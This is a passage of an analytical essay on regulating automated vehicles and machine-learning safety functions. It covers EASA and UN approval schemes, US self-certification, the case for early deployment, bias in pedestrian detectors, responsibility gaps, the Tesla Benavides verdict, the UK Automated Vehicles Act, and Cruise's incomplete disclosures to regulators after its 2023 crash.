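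Most of this framework is not yet binding. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. EASA says the paper is not definitive guidance, but applicants and the agency can use it to prepare a certification project until formal rules exist. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements. In June 2026, it released a draft third issue of the concept paper. According to EASA's announcement (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3. Comments closed on 12 August. In its paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA still described both documents as proposals.

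### The United States: certify first, investigate later

American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards. NHTSA doesn't approve each model before sale, but it can investigate defects and seek a recall. Waymo's school bus recall, for example, came after NHTSA opened an investigation.

US federal vehicle safety standards mostly regulate equipment such as brakes, mirrors and seat belts, and regulators wrote them assuming that a person would drive. A maker whose vehicle lacks some of that equipment can ask for an exemption, as Zoox did for a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. A car with ordinary controls can meet the standards whatever software drives it. So neither a certificate of compliance nor an exemption for missing mirrors is good evidence that a learned component recognises pedestrians.

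California also requires advance approval through DMV permits, which the agency can later restrict, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving. This is closer to aviation practice, but it applies in only one state.

The National Academies recommend that makers demonstrate sufficient safety before a system goes into broad use. They compare this with the way review boards approve medical experiments on people and check the experiments again as the work proceeds. The recommendation is sound for hazards that a developer can foresee and stage in a test, such as a closed lane or a stopped school bus. But developers can't prove a low death rate in advance, because that takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. A permit that starts with a small fleet in a narrow domain and expands gradually fits the evidence better than a single decision to approve or refuse.

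### Type approval in Europe and under UN rules

Under type approval, an authority checks a vehicle type before the maker may sell it, usually with the help of a technical testing body. Many countries outside North America follow common UN vehicle regulations and accept each other's approvals. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, sets specific requirements and tests for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. This approach suits a narrow function, but nobody can list every test that matters for automated driving in general. UN negotiators have therefore drafted a broader regulation that combines tests with a safety case, an audit of how the maker manages safety, and monitoring after approval.

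Prior approval is awkward for software that changes every few weeks. Requiring a full new approval for each update would delay even urgent corrections, but requiring none would soon leave the software on the road very different from the approved version. In practice, someone has to judge which changes are large enough to require a new assessment, and Waymo's August 2025 release shows how hard that is.

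Factory machines in the EU come under different law. For most machinery, the maker can declare conformity without an outside assessor. But the Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".

"Self-evolving" clearly describes a sensor that keeps learning after installation, but it fits less well when the maker fixes a trained network's parameters before selling it. Developers of safety functions usually choose fixed parameters, so a narrow reading would exempt many large networks from the outside assessment, even though fixing a network's parameters doesn't make it easier to specify.

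### When a safety case becomes advocacy

The people who write a safety case usually want the product approved. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that trying to show that a system is safe leads people to collect supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. She recommends that engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe.

The standard example of a failed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger. Those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork.

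Defenders of safety cases reply that people can fill in a checklist just as thoughtlessly, and that a written argument at least gives a critic something to attack. They also propose recording what evidence would prove each claim wrong and having someone outside the project look for it.

SMIRK gives both sides some support. Its developers had no product to sell, followed a careful method and used separate engineers for verification, although those engineers belonged to the same research consortium. The case still reached a favourable conclusion, even though it gave two versions of one limit and the miss rate was about 30 times higher for simulated men than for simulated women. But anyone can find these problems, because the tables are public. Companies rarely publish their safety cases in such detail, so a regulator needs access to the test results as well as the argument. EASA advises authorities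 to settle early what documents, audit access and test evidence they need.

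## Acceptable risk, fairness and responsibility

A regulator with full access to a safety case still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and test results can't settle that. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the standard defines unreasonable risk by society's moral concepts, which leaves the moral judgement to someone else. The most developed debate about that judgement is over whether to allow driverless cars that still kill people, but fewer than human drivers do.

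### The argument for early deployment

1. Human drivers kill many people.
2. An automated system crashes less per mile.
3. So each year of delay costs lives that the system would have saved.
4. Therefore regulators should allow the system as soon as it is safer than the average driver.

Few people dispute the first premise. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* cites NHTSA's count of 39,254 US road deaths in 2024 and an early estimate of 36,640 for 2025.

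In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research institute, made the best-known case for introducing autonomous cars before they are nearly perfect. They modelled 500 futures, two of which RAND describes in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). In one, cars that are 10 percent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90 percent safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every future they modelled.

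A rough calculation shows where those lives come from. If D is the number of yearly deaths without automation, m the share of miles that automated cars drive and r their reduction in deaths per mile, then

$$\text{lives saved per year} = D \times m \times r$$

If crashes kill 37,000 people a year, cars that drive 1 percent of miles and are 10 percent safer save 37 lives a year. Cars that drive 80 percent of miles and are 90 percent safer save about 26,600. Nearly all the benefit comes in the later years, so the argument works only if early sales bring those years forward. Kalra and Groves assume they do, because learned systems improve with experience on the road. But Waymo drives nearly four million miles a week with fewer than 5,000 cars, so developers may be able to learn from a limited service without selling to everyone.

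RAND also says that the model predicts neither how fast the cars will spread nor how fast they will improve. It works out the consequences of whatever the user assumes. Kalra herself thought that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry, and that the right moment was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". (RAND discloses that her husband ran a company developing automated vehicles and says that he had no influence on the work.)

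A larger difficulty is that nobody can check whether a new car meets the 10 percent threshold. Showing a 10 percent reduction in deaths would take more than 40 billion miles of driving, roughly four times as many as showing a 20 percent reduction. A regulator who followed the rule could easily approve a car that caused 10 percent more deaths.

### Safer than whom, and because of what?

For Waymo, the second premise has good support on city streets, where IIHS found 68 percent fewer crashes per mile. That result doesn't apply to other companies. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes by Tesla's robotaxis in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. It compared that rate with Tesla's figure for the average American driver, which is one minor collision every 229,000 miles.

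The fourfold gap may be misleading, because companies have to report scrapes that a human driver would ignore. If only 22 percent of Tesla's crashes were serious enough for a police report, as Teoh and colleagues found across other operators, its rate of such crashes would be about one per 260,000 miles, close to the human figure. There are too few crashes to confirm or refute the second premise for Tesla.

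A lower crash rate may also come from something other than the automated driving. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a "risk subsidy", in which automatic emergency braking makes new cars safer while the driving automation makes them slightly less safe. The paper cites an analysis of early users of one supervised feature, who had an estimated 11 percent more crashes with the feature on than off. Their cars still crashed less than the average car. In such a case, delaying the automation would cause no additional deaths, provided people could buy the same car with only the emergency braking.

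The average driver is a low standard. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* notes that Waymo also compares its software with a hypothetical driver who is always sober and attentive. A system that is safer than the average driver but not as safe as the hypothetical one would still save lives if it replaced a typical mix of drivers, but it might not if it replaced careful professional drivers.

### Koopman's objections

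Philip Koopman accepts that automated cars should crash no more often than human drivers do, but denies that this is enough. A thought experiment in his paper *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* supposes that wealthy robotaxi passengers face no risk while the risk to pedestrians triples. In 2022, roughly 40,000 people died on US roads, 7,522 of them pedestrians. Tripling the pedestrian deaths and removing all the others gives about 22,600 deaths, a fall of more than 40 percent. But an average resident's yearly risk of dying as a pedestrian would rise from about 2.3 to 6.8 in 100,000.

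Waymo's injury rate on city streets was not significantly higher than the human rate for any type of crash, including those with pedestrians and cyclists, so its cars are unlikely to have shifted a large amount of risk onto people outside them.

If such a transfer did occur, an absolute ban on it could lead to more deaths than it prevented. Suppose a system would reduce a city's road deaths from 100 to 50 a year but raise the number of cyclists among them from four to five. Blocking the system to protect cyclists would save one cyclist a year but leave 51 other people to die. Koopman's condition is milder, since it forbids only a "substantive" increase for an identifiable group. In a case like this, I think a regulator should allow the system on condition that the company finds and fixes whatever endangers cyclists, and should withdraw permission if it doesn't.

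Koopman's second objection concerns harm that human drivers rarely cause. Koopman and Widen list a robotaxi that hit the back half of a bendy bus because it was tracking only the front half, one that drove into wet concrete, and groups that stopped in the street when a concert overloaded the phone network. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that what matters is how often such errors happen compared with human drivers' dangerous errors.

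That reply is right for errors that cause crashes, because the crash count already includes them. The count leaves out the harm done when a blocked street delays a fire engine. Waymo had about 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than expected from human drivers, so delays and obstructions would have to cause harm on that scale to cancel the benefit. None of the incidents in the fire department's 74 reports had definitely led to an injury. Any estimate of the hidden harm would also have to include rare disasters, such as a fleet blocking roads during an earthquake, and the miles driven so far provide little evidence about those.

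The third objection is that negligence law treats each act separately. Koopman and Widen write that saving 1000 lives does not excuse one homicide. For instance, a company could find that rolling slowly through stop signs prevents rear-end collisions. If one of its cars then killed a pedestrian at a stop sign, those statistics should not, in their view, be a defence for the company, because they would not be one for a human driver.

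This is persuasive as a rule about liability, but it doesn't show that a regulator should keep the cars off the road. A hospital can employ a surgeon whose patients do better than average and still owe damages for an operation she performs carelessly. Similarly, a state can permit a fleet because it saves lives and still make the company pay for every negligent crash.

Koopman is partly predicting what the public will tolerate, not arguing for what it ought to tolerate. In a reply to a reader, Koopman says that society will compare robotaxis with human drivers incident by incident because people will demand it, not because it is best on utilitarian grounds. A company has to take that prediction seriously, but a regulator who acted on it alone would let more people die in ordinary crashes because those attract less attention.

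### People who never chose the risk

A robotaxi passenger chooses to get in, but a pedestrian on the same street has no say. Requiring every bystander's consent would give each of them a veto, and the same rule would forbid ordinary cars. People who impose risks on others therefore need a justification other than consent.

One justification for exposing bystanders to a machine's risks is that their own overall risk falls. A pedestrian who is less likely to be hit by a robotaxi than by the car it replaced has little ground for complaint, even if the company makes a profit. A lower total risk isn't enough, because the risk to some groups could still rise. The justification also fails when a company exposes people to extra danger today so that its software will be safer for others later. Uber was in that position in 2018, when one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg. Its test fleet had driven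 far fewer miles than human drivers typically cover per death.

Bystanders share few of the other benefits. Passengers get transport, which matters most to people who can't drive, and companies get revenue. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article that supports robotaxis with reservations, notes that a fleet's cars are likely to be much newer than the average American car, which is over 12 years old. Newer cars protect the people inside better, and those with emergency braking can also protect pedestrians.

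Political approval can also substitute for personal consent, but then it matters who votes. In California, state agencies decide where robotaxis may run. Baron quotes a state senator, Dave Cortese, who objects that local officials have no power over the vehicles. After a Waymo killed a well-known shop cat in San Francisco, a city supervisor demanded that county voters decide. Local control would give the people at risk more say, but it could leave a single region with dozens of different rules. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has said she believes society will accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies are open about safety. That is a reason for companies to publish mileage and crash data, which most of Waymo's competitors don't do.

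### Whom detectors miss

A perception system could transfer risk to some kinds of people by missing them more often than others. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight published pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from Europe and the United States. Two annotators recorded the apparent sex and age of each clearly visible pedestrian at least 50 pixels tall. The American images already had skin-tone labels. The study counted a person as missed if none of the detector's boxes overlapped the annotated box by more than half.

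| Group | Miss rate, all images | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Every detector missed significantly more children than adults. Better detectors didn't close the gap. Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate, missed 5 percent of adults and 26 percent of children. An earlier study by Martim Brandao also found higher miss rates for children in all 24 older methods it tested. The night figure for children is less certain because it is based on only about 70 children.

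By day, the detectors missed men and women at nearly the same rate, but at night all eight missed women more often, six of them significantly. The average difference by skin tone was not significant, and the three detectors that did show a significant difference all missed lighter-skinned people more often.

The first version of the paper, from August 2023, reported that detectors were about 7.5 percentage points worse for darker-skinned people, and newspapers repeated the figure. The revised version reports that they were on average 0.4 points worse for lighter-skinned people. In 2019, Benjamin Wilson and colleagues had found two general detectors to be about five points less accurate for darker skin on the same collection of American images. So the evidence on skin tone is mixed and depends on the detector and the measure, unlike the consistent evidence on children.

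Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because children are small. A child 1.1 metres tall at 31 metres looks as tall in the image as a 1.75-metre adult at 50 metres. If a detector can only find people who look at least that tall, the car will be 19 metres closer to the child than to the adult when it detects them. A car at 50 km/h needs about 32 metres to stop gently, so it would have to brake harder for the child.

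These miss rates come from research models that process one photograph at a time, without lidar or a tracker, so they don't describe any car on the road. Companies don't publish comparable figures for their own systems. The results show which groups a developer should test separately. Developers can't always guess these groups in advance. In SMIRK's safety case, for example, simulated men were the group with the far higher miss rate.

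Equal miss rates would be a poor goal by themselves, because a developer could achieve them by making the detector worse for adults. Better questions are whether children are safer than they would be with human drivers, who also find small people harder to see, and then whether a sharper camera or more training images would reduce the remaining gap between children and adults at a reasonable cost.

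### The trolley problem and the Moral Machine

In the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a runaway tram will kill five people unless the driver steers it onto a track where it will kill one. Many people have asked how a driverless car should choose in a similar emergency. The Moral Machine, an online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018, collected almost 40 million answers from 233 countries and territories. Each question showed a car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes. The people at risk differed in number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and in whether they were crossing legally.

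Respondents most strongly preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included many in East Asia. The respondents were volunteers who had found the website, so they don't represent their countries well. Even a representative sample would only show what people prefer, and if most people preferred to save those of high status, that wouldn't make it right for a car to do so.

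Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that the comparison misdescribes the decisions car makers face. In the trolley problem, one person decides on the spot and knows exactly what will happen, whereas engineers decide years ahead, together with regulators and others, and know only probabilities. The survey's scenarios also depend on abilities a car may not have. The software in Tempe never recognised a pedestrian, so it could not have compared pedestrians by age. A car that detects a danger early enough to weigh its options can usually brake.

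Engineers do choose who bears risk, but their choices are less dramatic than the trolley problem. Suppose that leaving an extra half metre when passing cyclists lowers the number of cyclists hit from four to two per ten million passes, and raises head-on collisions from one to two. Total collisions fall from five to four, but the passengers' risk doubles. The setting affects who gets hurt, even though the car never has to pick a victim. Defenders of the trolley problem can fairly say that it prepares people to think about such trade-offs. The Moral Machine helps little with them because its respondents chose between certain deaths, never between small changes in risk.

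For real emergencies, a simple rule may be enough. A German government ethics commission ruled in 2017 that cars must not choose victims by personal characteristics, though it left open whether they may reduce the number of people hurt. Koopman and Widen suggest that once a car expects to harm someone, it may brake or steer to reduce the harm, but not towards a person who wasn't already in danger. For example, a car about to hit a tree must not swerve into a pedestrian to save its passengers. They concede that more people may sometimes die as a result, but they expect such cases to be a small fraction of crashes, and a larger fraction would point to more serious problems with the car than its ethical rules.

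### A gap in responsibility

After a crash, people want to know who is responsible. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that for machines that learn, the answer may be nobody:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and could control it.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can fully predict or control its behaviour.
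3. So a learning machine can cause harm for which no one is responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept a "responsibility gap".

The second premise is weaker for safety functions than for the machines Matthias had in mind, which keep learning in use. When the parameters are fixed, developers can test the version that will be used, though they still can't predict every output.

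The first premise is too strong. A company that releases a detector with a known miss rate can't predict whom the detector will miss, but it knows the detector will miss someone. Similarly, the owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for a bite without having predicted it. The company is responsible because it could foresee the kind of harm and chose to run the risk.

Responsibility also means several things. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish blame for a wrong, the duty to explain what happened, and the duty to prevent it in future. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for a crash that no reasonable test would have predicted, but someone can still owe compensation, an explanation and a repair, and a legislature can decide who. That leaves a narrow version of Matthias's responsibility gap, limited to cases in which a person dies, everyone acted reasonably, and the family has nobody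 to blame. This also happens when a well-maintained machine breaks.

### The moral crumple zone and the Uber operator

Matthias feared that nobody would be responsible, but the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned in 2019 that people would blame the wrong person. She calls this a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, a human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the system and its maker. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the machinery that had confused them.

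The Tempe crash shows some of what she meant. In March 2019, a county prosecutor in Arizona found no basis for criminally charging Uber. In 2020, a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a civil settlement with the victim's family within weeks of the crash.

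The operator could still have braked in time if she had been watching the road, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had also weakened its supervision and the car's emergency braking. Only the operator faced criminal punishment, so the criminal law addressed only one of several causes.

Matthias's responsibility gap hardly appears in this case. The detector's errors in classifying the pedestrian may have been hard to predict, but identifiable people made the decisions that left the car without a backup.

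### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. According to Carrier Management (2026), he bent down to look for his dropped phone and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

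In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned a third of the fault to Tesla and the rest to the driver, McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla's share was $42.6 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The jury found that Tesla's design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make McGee inattentive. Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

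Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla also claims, according to Electrek (2026), that a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the limit applies to the $42.6 million, Tesla would owe about $170 million in total instead of $243 million.

*Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Tesla was urging the appeal court to set the verdict aside, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, had caused the crash. The plaintiffs had told the court in September that Tesla misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was.

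If the jury's division of fault is upheld, it will show that a court can avoid the moral crumple zone. McGee was plainly careless, and the jury gave him most of the blame but also found Tesla partly at fault. The verdict has less bearing on Matthias's responsibility gap, because the jury based Tesla's share on how it had designed and introduced the product. People at Tesla made those choices, and the jury could judge them without an explanation of a neural network's output.

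The appeal has also become a dispute about incentives. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce argue that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability rewards companies for making safer products. A company that has to pay for crashes caused by foreseeable inattention has a reason to monitor drivers better, but very large and unpredictable awards may also discourage companies from offering features that prevent crashes.

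### Assigning liability in advance

The Benavides family waited more than six years for a verdict, and the appeal was still pending after seven and a half. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle much of the question of who is responsible before anyone is hurt. A vehicle can be authorised as self-driving only if a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", takes responsibility for how it drives. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", can't be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. For cars with nobody in charge on board, a licensed operator has its own duties. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

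The Act also requires the government to write its safety principles with the goal of making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer overall. The goal of safer roads overall matches the early-deployment argument. The comparison with careful and competent drivers is a stricter test because it leaves out drunk and reckless drivers, and it partly answers Koopman's complaint about negligence.

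These rules close most of Matthias's responsibility gap by making the company responsible for how the car drives, whether or not it could have predicted a particular error. Regulators can fine the company, order changes or withdraw the authorisation. No one goes to prison merely because the software made a mistake, but managers can face criminal charges if their company gives regulators false or misleading information about safety, which is something managers can control.

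The Act would have done less in the two American cases, because neither car would have counted as an authorised self-driving vehicle. Uber's car was a prototype under test with a safety driver, and Autopilot is partial automation. The people at the wheel would have kept a driver's ordinary duties. The Act does restrict advertising that could make people think a car drives itself when it doesn't, which is relevant to the plaintiffs' claim that McGee was misled. The government planned to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet tested it.

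A moral crumple zone could still form when an authorised car asks its user-in-charge to take over. The user's protection from prosecution ends after a transition period, even if they haven't yet understood the situation. If takeover times vary as widely on the road as they do in experiments, a period that suits the average person will leave some people legally responsible for a car they can't yet control.

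## How companies, workers and cities are affected

Britain's penalties for misleading regulators matter because regulators learn much of what they know about a machine from the company that runs it. Two sociological theories about how organisations handle danger and bad news help to explain what went wrong at Cruise in 2023.

### Accidents that nobody planned for

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems with two properties will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, which means that one event leads to the next too fast for anyone to step in. A university is complex, but people there have time to correct most mistakes. A nuclear plant has both properties,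 and extra safety devices can make it more dangerous by adding interactions.

Some of Waymo's school bus violations show how complex these systems are, because a feature that had worked before caused them after another part of the software changed. The Cruise crash shows both this complexity and how little time people may have to intervene. Koopman notes that outside engineers found no failed hardware or software. A mapping error and a wrong diagnosis of the impact together triggered the pull-over manoeuvre, and the car moved before any remote worker could object.

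Perrow's claim that such accidents are unavoidable is too strong for this case, because Cruise chose the tight coupling and could have made the car wait. Other researchers point to air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which have gone for long periods without the catastrophes Perrow would expect. His theory is also hard to refute, since almost any accident looks complex once investigators have traced its causes. It is most useful as advice on how to deploy a machine, by building in time to wait wherever waiting is safe. It is a weaker argument against deploying cars at all than against deploying reactors, because a single car can kill only a few people, though this is less reassuring when a fault in shared software could affect a whole fleet.

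### How warnings become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed in the cold. Engineers had seen damage to such seals on earlier flights, but they found it more acceptable after each safe return, until they treated it as an ordinary risk even though the design had never allowed it. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, nobody set out to break a rule, and each decision seemed reasonable compared with the previous one.

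The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but even if every flight had carried a 4 percent chance of disaster, there would have been a 38 percent chance of 24 flights without one.

Cruise also had warnings before its October 2023 crash. Its cars had blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. In August, a week after California approved an expansion of its service, one collided with a fire engine and a passenger was hurt. The DMV then asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Koopman considers the interference with emergency crews ample warning that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, but by the rule of three, that record is compatible with one such injury every 1.7 million miles. The chief executive called the October crash an "edge case" and kept the fleet running.

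This resembles what Vaughan described, but there is less evidence. She could trace how the engineers' idea of acceptable damage changed from flight to flight. The published investigation of Cruise didn't cover the company's safety processes, so outsiders can't tell whether its engineers relaxed a limit or never set one.

### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise's disclosures are much better documented. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people for a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. More than 100 employees had information about the dragging before the company briefed officials the day after the crash.

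| Audience | What Cruise disclosed about the dragging |
|---|---|
| Mayor's office, NHTSA and DMV, 3 October | Tried to play the full video over poor connections, and didn't mention the dragging |
| City police, fire and transport officials, 3 October | Played the full video and discussed the dragging |
| Press | Showed a clip that ended before the dragging |
| NHTSA, written reports after one and ten days | Left it out |
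| NHTSA, written report after 30 days | Included it, along with a recall |

Cruise's staff planned to let the video "speak for itself" and expected officials to ask questions. Its managers were preoccupied with early press reports that had wrongly blamed the robotaxi for the first collision. Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) quotes a spokesman's internal message: "We have no obligation to share anything with the press."

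Vaughan's theory fits this behaviour better than it fits the crash. Koopman describes a common attitude in the industry of not volunteering information that regulators haven't asked for. To people with that habit, playing a video without comment can seem like disclosure. That would explain why so many people knew about the dragging but didn't make sure that the regulators did, though self-interest would explain it equally well.

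Quinn Emanuel criticised Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" (Fortune, 2024) but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. That conclusion deserves some caution because Cruise and General Motors were the firm's clients, and the firm didn't interview any regulators and couldn't determine which video the DMV saw. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

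Cruise's silence harmed the company far more than the fine did. The DMV suspended its permits three weeks after the crash, the chief executive resigned, and Cruise cut 24 percent of its workforce. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

These findings are relevant to whether a particular company should operate. American regulators depend on companies' own crash reports, and a company that leaves out the worst part of a crash gives regulators reason to doubt its other reports. The findings are little evidence of whether another company's cars are safe.

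### Public roads as a laboratory

Developers have to test a driverless car on real streets before they can finish it, so everyone on those streets takes part in the experiment. Stilgoe argues in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* that society therefore has to learn along with the machine. He uses "social learning" to mean the way a society and its institutions make sense of something new.

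The main case in *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, is a crash in Florida in May 2016. A Tesla on Autopilot hit a white truck at 74 mph, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. The public heard about it only in late June, when Tesla published a blog post that described Autopilot as in a "public beta phase". According to the article, federal investigators could tell from the data that the car hadn't detected the truck, but not why.

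Stilgoe warns of a privatisation of learning, in which a company uses a crash to improve its own software while regulators, competitors and other drivers learn much less. Deep learning makes this worse, because even the developers may be unable to explain an error. Following Perrow, he cites aviation as a better example, because the whole industry learns from each crash.

Companies reply that experience on the road makes the cars safer. When a human driver has a near miss, only that driver learns from it, but a company can correct the software in a whole fleet. Elon Musk went further in 2016, telling reporters they would be killing people if their articles put anyone off autonomous vehicles.

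The Austin school bus case supports part of each position. Waymo's software probably improved eventually. But without the cameras that the school district had installed on all 519 of its buses in 2024, nobody outside Waymo would have had a reliable count of how often its cars illegally passed them. In December 2025, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test, but the violations continued afterwards (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The parking lot test may not have reproduced what went wrong in traffic, such as the remote worker's wrong answer in January.

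Sharing data would not slow the machine's learning, so the industry's reply is not an argument against sharing. *How Driverless Cars Think*, a published response to Stilgoe, agrees that companies should share data with the public and each other. Companies have a commercial reason to refuse, because the data are expensive to collect and useful to competitors.

### Fire crews, school hours and parking tickets

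San Francisco's firefighters had to learn about robotaxis during emergencies. In January 2023, they broke a Cruise car's window to stop it from driving over their hoses. That August, the fire department reported that two stationary Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a pedestrian who had been hit by a bus and later died. Cruise said its video showed that the ambulance had room to pass. Outsiders had little way to tell who was right because there was no shared record of the scene.

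In November 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, and the district's police chief told CNN that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" (Wilkins, 2025, *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*). Atlanta's schools also asked Waymo not to offer rides during pickup and drop-off hours (Education Week, 2026).

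Waymo had some good arguments against a pause. It knew of no injuries from the violations, and *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes its statement that the sensors for detecting people kept working while a car passed a bus. At the rates in Waymo's own comparison, people driving the same trips during a pause would also have had about three more injury crashes per million miles than its cars.

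The company's safety chief also claimed, in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), that the November update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. The district's figures are not enough to test that claim. By mid-January it had recorded 24 violations by Waymo's cars and more than 7,000 by all vehicles, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026). Assuming both counts cover the same period, Waymo's cars did better than average only if they made up more than about one in 290 of the vehicles that came upon a stopped bus. Nobody has published that share, and the 24 violations include some from before the update.

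The district's police said that about 98 percent of the people who received one citation in the first semester did not receive a second. Comparing Waymo with these people is an unfair measure of danger, because Waymo owns a whole fleet and most people own a car or two. The comparison is a fairer measure of learning, since one piece of software drives the entire fleet and repeated the offence for months.

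Waymo could also have restricted its service without stopping it, by keeping its cars off streets with bus stops when buses use them, as it later kept them off roads that might flood. Children were visible in seven of the 22 incidents that a local television station counted, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* (2026), so this restriction seems a small burden by comparison. The dispute was therefore about how to run the service, and a company can lose a city's trust over that even if its cars reduce crashes overall.

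Press counts of odd manoeuvres are weaker evidence than the bus cameras, mainly because one fault can account for many of the incidents counted. In Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026), 77 percent of the tickets came from one behaviour, which a single change might end. The number of tickets also depends on where officers patrol, and a raw count doesn't account for how far the cars drove. Videos on social media overstate the problem even more because people share the strangest ones. Such reports help engineers find a fault, but they can't show how common it is.

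### Who trusts the cars

The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly surveys about 1,000 US drivers on how they would feel about riding in a self-driving vehicle. In early 2025, 13 percent said they would trust it, 61 percent said they would be afraid and 26 percent were unsure. Trust had risen from 9 percent a year earlier, more than chance would usually produce in samples of that size.

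AAA asks about riding in a driverless car, but most people will encounter one as pedestrians or other drivers, and they might accept it on the street without wanting to ride in it. *Rejecting acceptance* criticises the assumption that people who know more about the technology will accept and then adopt it, partly because this treats them as users rather than citizens. A well-informed person may still object to a robotaxi service for reasons unrelated to its crash rate, such as congestion or who controls the streets.

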